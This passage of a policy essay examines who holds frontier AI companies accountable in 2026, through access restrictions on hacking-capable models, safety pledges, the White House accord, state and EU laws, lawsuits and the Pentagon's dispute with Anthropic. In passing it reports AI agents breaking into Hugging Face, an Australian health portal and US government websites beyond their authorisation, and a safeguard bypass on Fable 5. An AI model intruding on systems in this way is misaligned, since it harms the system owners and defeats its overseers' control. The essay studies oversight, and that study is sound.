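Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism on earlier tools. When the first worms spread across the internet, people responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for anyone who reported a flaw, and computers remained available to buy. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were rough, when fifteen-year-olds shut down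 leading shopping sites, and think government action might have reduced the damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a policy of restriction depends on a single barrier. If somebody finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, that barrier fails for everyone, and a country that relied on it has no other protection. Defences spread across thousands of organisations are safer because they do not all fail together. Kapoor and Narayanan want to start building resilience now because attackers are not held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology, but this is also the best reason for delaying attackers.

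Kapoor and Narayanan's essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view that AI will change jobs slowly. By their account, he thinks its dangers are different because AI gains abilities that even its developers did not expect, in hacking, biology and perhaps many other fields. On this view, past technologies are a poor guide, and the government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he does not specify which restrictions he wants.

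Mythos Preview fits Thompson's description fairly well. Anthropic says the model's hacking skill came directly from its general skill with software, so a developer that wants a better programmer may also get a better hacker. The model also jumped ahead of the trend, which would have been hard to plan for. Older search programs mostly found places where software might be vulnerable and left experts to build the attack, while Mythos Preview found the vulnerabilities and built the attacks itself. The history that reassures Kapoor and Narayanan therefore covers only part of what was new in 2026.

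Thompson's argument is even stronger for biology, since nobody can repair the human immune system in two weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get.

They were right that a restriction gains little time. An American ban on selling Mythos Preview would not have bound Z.ai. It might have been worthwhile if defenders had used the five months better, but the May figures suggest that repairs were already the main problem. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments neglect this problem because a restriction takes one order from the executive branch, while resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at.

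### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026 people learned of so many serious flaws in widely used software that some called the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight incidents from about a week. They involved GitLab (a service where programmers keep their code) and a basic component of some Linux systems, among others. In another incident, someone accidentally posted details of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

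The most alarming flaws were two in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs over 70% of websites. They could let an attacker run programs on a website's computers. On October 21, the day of the repairs, companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline as a precaution.

AI helped defenders find these flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published the same day, credits the security firm Calif with finding one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, found both independently. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. That may be true, but an attacker who had found it earlier would have had good reason not to disclose it.

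However, Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a security audit had already found one flaw in 2024. PHP's developers disagreed for months about how to repair it, because each option risked breaking other software, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a full attack. The AI-assisted review in August 2026 convinced them that it was urgent. The AI system's main contribution here may have been to show how serious a known problem was.

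The group then prepared repairs in secret for about two months, which amounted to a small adaptation buffer of its own. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the group wanted to publish the flaws and repairs together because AI models can now build an attack very soon after a flaw becomes known. The plan almost worked, but the PHP Foundation had to release information early.

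AI's part in the rest of the wave is much less clear. The public evidence does not establish how many of the other flaws AI found, whether attackers used AI to exploit them, or whether anyone caused serious damage with an open-weight model. A rise in disclosures is poor evidence of a rise in harm, because defenders disclose more flaws when they search harder. The searching that Anthropic and OpenAI had paid for probably caused some of October's alarm. But attackers also learn from each disclosure where to look, so anyone slow to install the repair is in more danger than before.

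### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April as an open-weight model. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

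After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely defends it but is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" was a poor word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software. He also gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He observes that the trouble has so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure has kept working. He adds that he is not a security expert.

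Lambert also cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from people who visited it with Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, which is a real obstacle but one that criminals routinely overcome.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are good evidence against the most frightening predictions, but weaker evidence that a leak would have been harmless in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Mozilla, Microsoft and others had spent months repairing flaws that attackers could have exploited with Mythos Preview. September may have been calm because of those repairs, which would mean the buffer worked, or because a leak would have been harmless even in April, which would mean it achieved little. Many of the open-source flaws were still unrepaired in May, so the truth may well lie between these explanations. A month or two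 is also a short time in which to look for damage.

### Who could overrule Anthropic

Diffusion ended Anthropic's exclusive hold on the capability without anyone having to order it. A company that had hoped to rule through Mythos Preview would have lost its advantage within months. But Z.ai's release also gave criminals the same capability, and it did not repair the hospital's software. The outcome could therefore reassure someone worried about Anthropic's power, but not someone worried about being hacked.

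What happened before the open-weight release raises a separate problem. Anthropic decided which companies would get protection first, and no court, regulator or legislature is known to have reviewed its choice. UK AISI tested what Mythos Preview could do but did not choose the partners. The nearest thing to an outside forum was the White House, which gained more and more influence over access:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided |
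|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations got Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Late April | A plan to add about 70 companies met with opposition | White House |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations joined | Anthropic, after weeks of work with the government and others |
| June 12 | All customers lost two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government barred foreigners, and Anthropic then cut off everyone |
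| Late June | Over 100 American companies and agencies regained Mythos 5 | The government |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned to the public | The government lifted its order |
| By September | Anyone could download GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |

The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describe the April objection, which officials had not announced. The officials had security concerns and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. The company replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

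The White House could question Anthropic, judge its plan and make trouble for it, so it had much of what Bovens requires of a forum. But it was a poor forum for the organisations that had been left out. The Decoder reports that the National Security Agency was using the model, so officials may have wanted to keep scarce computing power for the government. They also objected to giving more defenders access, and there is no sign that they heard from any hospital waiting for it. If their objection delayed the expansion until June, it used up about five weeks of a five-month buffer.

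Anthropic's judgement also went largely unchecked. On June 2 it wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Within ten days it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, with much stronger safeguards than earlier models. The American government and AISI helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours in all, but Anthropic decided when they were good enough.

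The government then moved from informal pressure to an order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter of June 12 gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the order still had all three features by which Kapoor and Narayanan recognise an extraordinary intervention: it acted on a feared harm, burdened people who had done nothing wrong and bypassed the ordinary procedures of government.

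The government's history with Anthropic made an unexplained order harder to trust. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have liked the government being able to switch off its products at will.

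The order lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 returned first to "government-approved organizations", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), so by late June officials were choosing the partners. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Neither arrangement gave excluded organisations a way to challenge the decision.

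## The record of accountability mechanisms for AI companies

AI companies answer to someone for some of what they do, although a hospital that wanted Mythos Preview in May 2026 had nobody to appeal to. The companies have published promises, set up safety teams and signed an accord with the president, and they now face new laws and lawsuits. Following Bovens, we can ask which body judges the company under each arrangement, what that body can find out, and what it can do if the company behaves badly.

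### Promises and boards

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which specified the precautions needed at each level of AI capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the matching precautions were ready.

Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit, because if one developer stops and the rest carry on, the world gets much the same models a few months later, possibly from people who take fewer precautions. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023.

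The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on disclosure. The company writes risk reports, publishes them with some redactions, and has provisions for outside reviewers to examine them. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outside review lets other people learn more, but the company writes the rules for choosing the reviewers, and a critical review does not oblige it to stop. It can also change the policy whenever it likes, and Anthropic's own list shows three further versions by the end of May.

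Anthropic's safety promises are some evidence of what its leaders want, but nobody outside can hold the company to them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word by dropping a safety pledge, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The second view goes too far, because two days after dropping the pledge, Anthropic refused the Defense Secretary's demand to give up its limits on military use.

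A board of directors has more power, since it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, then left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the dismissal didn't last because the company could not run without the people who opposed it.

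At a lower level within the company, OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported change as a restructuring. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In either case, OpenAI could reorganise its safety work without anyone else's approval.

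Companies also weigh internal warnings against their release schedules. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *The New York Times* later reported that staff had warned managers months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Internal checks sometimes work, though. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

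### The accord at the White House

The next day, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The companies agreed to four voluntary steps:

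1. Adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. Give staff the job of making sure that models do not break into other people's systems.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work.
4. Set up a committee of the company's own board to read the internal and external auditors' reports.

The auditor is the most useful part of the accord, because an outsider would see things that the company might prefer not to disclose. But the auditor reports to the board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the report. Publicly traded companies handle their accounts in a similar way, with an outside auditor reporting to a committee of the board. That arrangement works as well as it does partly because the law also requires these companies to publish their accounts, and regulators and shareholders can sue if the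 figures are false. The accord adopted the committee but not the requirement to publish or the right to sue.

The White House announced no means of enforcing its safety accord with major AI developers, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consequences for companies that broke it but did not specify them. Trump also wanted a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but at the time he named no members and gave it no powers.

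Supporters, including Zuckerberg, see the accord as a first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it positive in many ways despite unanswered questions. The signatories wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A legislature could make the accord much stronger by requiring the auditor to report to a regulator as well. That looked unlikely in September, since Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

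### Laws in force

Three laws apply, or soon will, to the developers of frontier models. GovAI writes that frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for all three.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
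| Who judges | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission |
| What they can learn | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, serious incidents within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety frameworks, serious incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents, risk assessments, serious incidents; the Commission can also test the model |
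| What they can impose | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; it can also order a model off the market |

SB 53 took effect about three years after the release of ChatGPT. That is fast compared with the 22 years before the first federal railway law, but still long enough for six successive six-month leads. The law also covers the case that worries Cotra most, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office may therefore learn of a danger from a model that no customer has tried, though it relies on the company's own account.

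California has little power to act on what it learns. It can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. The European Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause almost as easily as Anthropic dropped its own, although it would have to explain why.

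The incidents of 2026 show why a duty to report matters. Görgen recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. It then left the case off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting rules. Even if SB 53's deadline had applied from the day OpenAI found out, the law would not have required it to tell Australia, because reports under the law go to California. The law might not have required a report at all, since most of its definition of a serious incident involves death, injury or a much higher risk of catastrophe, and a break-in that hurts nobody could fall outside it.

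The EU has the strongest formal powers, but the Commission has been able to use them for only four months. They also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that a Californian laboratory uses only for its own research may fall largely outside them.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Protections for job applicants rejected by an employer's software were originally due in August 2026, so the amendment delays them by 16 months.

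The United States had no comparable federal law when the companies met Trump. According to Duball, Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in the House task force's AI report, which was published in December 2024, less than two years earlier. A power to demand documents, the kind of flexible control that Collingridge's advice favours, would have stayed useful longer.

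### Courts

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida's did so in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

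Courts do well on all three parts of Bovens's definition. A judge can order a company to hand over internal emails and its executives to testify under oath. If the company loses, it may have to pay damages or change its product. Attorneys general, most of them elected, can act for residents who never subscribed and could not afford a lawyer. But the suits are only weeks or months old, and although OpenAI has to answer the allegations, they have not been proven.

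A class action over the Hugging Face break-in could affect AI law more widely. According to Duball, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's law against computer hacking and argue that the AI agent's autonomy is no defence. If a court agrees, developers will have a strong financial reason to watch their agents closely. If the court rejects that argument, a company might escape liability for an agent's actions even when it would be liable for the same actions by an employee.

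Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and someone has to know about the harm first, so it is hard to sue over a model that a company uses in secret. Courts can take years, but a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before it ends. AT&T, for example, licensed its transistor patents cheaply while its case was still going on.

### Public pressure

Pressure from researchers produced one of the fastest results, sooner than any court or regulator would have acted. According to Konwinski, Anthropic gave up its policy of silently degrading answers in June 2026, the same month that researchers objected to it.

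The researchers had an advantage because they understood the product and the company could change the policy at little cost. Critics also attacked Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause, but the company did not restore the pledge. Doing so could have meant losing its place at the frontier. Public pressure may therefore be weakest where the most money is at stake.

People also have to notice that something is wrong. A programmer who gets a poor answer will probably blame the question or try again rather than suspect that the developer degraded the answer on purpose. OpenAI itself missed some of the intrusions by its agents. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that the agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

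### Proposals nobody has tried

Cotra suggests two rules, each of which a third party would have to check. The first would require a company to let anyone buy any model it uses internally. In the earlier example, a company uses a model privately for three months, and an open-weight developer matches it four months after release. Under the rule, customers could buy the model on the first day the company used it, and the open-weight version might arrive after four months instead of seven, because its developer could start copying the model's answers sooner.

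A company could obey the rule and still keep its advantage by charging a price nobody could pay, or by reserving nearly all its chips for its own researchers. Someone would have to decide whether the price and the supply were fair, and the railway regulators had trouble judging even the price of moving grain.

It is also unclear what counts as the same model, because safeguards on public versions block much of what a developer's own staff can do. A company that only has to sell the guarded version keeps exclusive use of the abilities that matter most in a conflict, but if it has to sell the unguarded version, criminals can buy it too. Letting only approved defenders buy the unguarded version would be a compromise, but someone would have to approve them, and Anthropic and the White House held that power over Mythos in 2026.

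Cotra's second rule would make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to do otherwise. This would help against an executive who wanted to use AI to seize power, if the auditor could see how the company trained the model. It would help less against a president who could change the law or decide how officials interpreted it. The law also doesn't cover many questions, and a model still has to do something in those cases.

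Davidson and colleagues propose dividing authority over AI systems among several bodies. AI companies would share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and set rules for legitimate use that cover military work, hacking, AI research and strategy. Governments would increase their oversight of the companies and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

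A rough calculation shows that dividing authority can block more abuse but also more legitimate requests. Suppose three officials must all approve any use of a powerful hacking model, and each would refuse an illegitimate request 90% of the time. If they decide independently, such a request gets through one time in a thousand. If all three owe their jobs to the same president and the other two follow the first one's decision, it gets through one time in ten. But if each independent official also refuses 10% of legitimate requests by mistake, 27% of those requests fail, which could include a hospital's urgent request for help.

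Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30, 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

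Such an agreement could give AI companies a way to obstruct one another, which Madison wanted rivals to have and these companies now lack. It would also address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause, since no company would have to stop alone. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If the laboratories judge each other, each has a reason to be lenient when it expects to be judged next, and outsiders still have no say. OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would also miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. And if only American companies signed, a Chinese competitor could continue development while they paused.

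### Objections to stronger oversight

Capture is the most common worry, and critics can already point to examples. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start by early 2027. According to Görgen, it would help decide how companies report incidents, even though OpenAI had been slow to report its own. Anthropic has also circulated a bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

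Captured rules can be too strict for rivals or too weak for the companies that wrote them. A captured licensing agency could do real damage by using strict requirements to keep new competitors out. The critics' two examples, however, would produce weak rules. In the earlier calculation, a weak rule lowers *r*, the share of harm prevented, but adds little to *K*, the loss if someone captures the checks. SB 53 limits the risk of shutting out competitors because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and it doesn't let officials refuse permission to release a model. Capture is therefore a good reason to be careful about licensing but a weaker reason to oppose disclosure.

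Another objection is that officials know less about AI than the companies they would judge. Trump made a version of it in defending self-policing: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." But Transluce found intrusions that OpenAI had missed, so a company does not always know best what its own systems are doing. Many questions can also be decided without technical knowledge, such as when a judge rules on whether OpenAI told Australia in time. The objection is much stronger for hidden loyalties, which even the company's own engineers may be unable to find.

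Responsibility can also be spread among so many parties that nobody is held accountable. If Moonshot published a model, an American company hosted it, and a customer gave it a vague instruction that led it to break into a hospital's computers, each of the three could blame the others or the model. According to Duball, Anthropic told potential investors that it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from chatbots.

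Legislators can largely settle who is responsible by naming the responsible party in advance, as the law already does by making employers answer for what their staff do at work. Companies can also name a person, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's employees identified Brockman as the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions, apparently without difficulty. Holding a developer accountable is harder when it is abroad and has already published the model's weights, because an American court may have no power over it and cannot order it to recall the model.

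Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary measures, such as the June order against Fable 5, which had all three marks of such a measure. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a measure can be extraordinary without having all three, and that each one it has raises the standard of justification. They also fear that the powers would keep growing. AI will not be the last digital technology that people can use for harm, so an exception made for AI could become a permanent power over what people may build and publish. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop.

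SB 53 does well on this test. It applies before any harm has happened, but it mostly requires companies to disclose information, and a legislature passed it in the usual way. Cotra's sale rule would interfere much more with a company's business, but the test's concern about burdening people who are not responsible for the harm barely applies to it. Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind companies restricted because criminals might misuse their tools, whereas Cotra is worried about what the company itself might do. This difference also suggests a limit for such laws, which could hold companies responsible for their own conduct without giving officials power over who else may own or run a model.

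### Who judges the Pentagon

Oversight can also go wrong when the overseer answers to nobody. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an important customer of Anthropic. The company's contracts barred it from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused the following month. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion:

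| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses |
| February 26 | Anthropic refused |
| March 3 | Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk |
| March 6 | The department ordered its removal within 180 days |
| June 3 | Hegseth refused to reconsider |
| August 27 | A federal court in California set aside a parallel designation made under a different law |
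| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the March designation |

Hegseth had a concern similar to Cotra's. His department feared that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in later versions and that the software might stop working when needed. An official also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. Even so, a customer may reasonably refuse to buy a product whose maker limits its use.

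But Hegseth made the accusation against Anthropic, judged it and then ruled on the company's request to reconsider. The department said the matter was too urgent for advance notice, so Anthropic could respond only after the decision. That urgency is hard to reconcile with reports that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring.

Two courts then reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the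 designation unlawful retaliation. A federal appeals court upheld the designation (ABC News, 2026).

The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the law did not require a bad motive. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

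Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a designated threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling because it leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

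Henderson's point applies beyond defence contracts, because a head of government who wants an AI company's help to seize power needs one that will agree. Anthropic could afford to refuse and then spend months in court, but a smaller supplier with one large government contract probably could not. An accountability law for AI companies therefore needs to limit the officials who enforce it, for example by requiring advance notice, written reasons and a right of appeal to someone other than the official who made the decision.

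Courts can provide such a limit, but slowly. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20 Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By then the designation had lasted more than eight months, longer than the company's lead in the original example.
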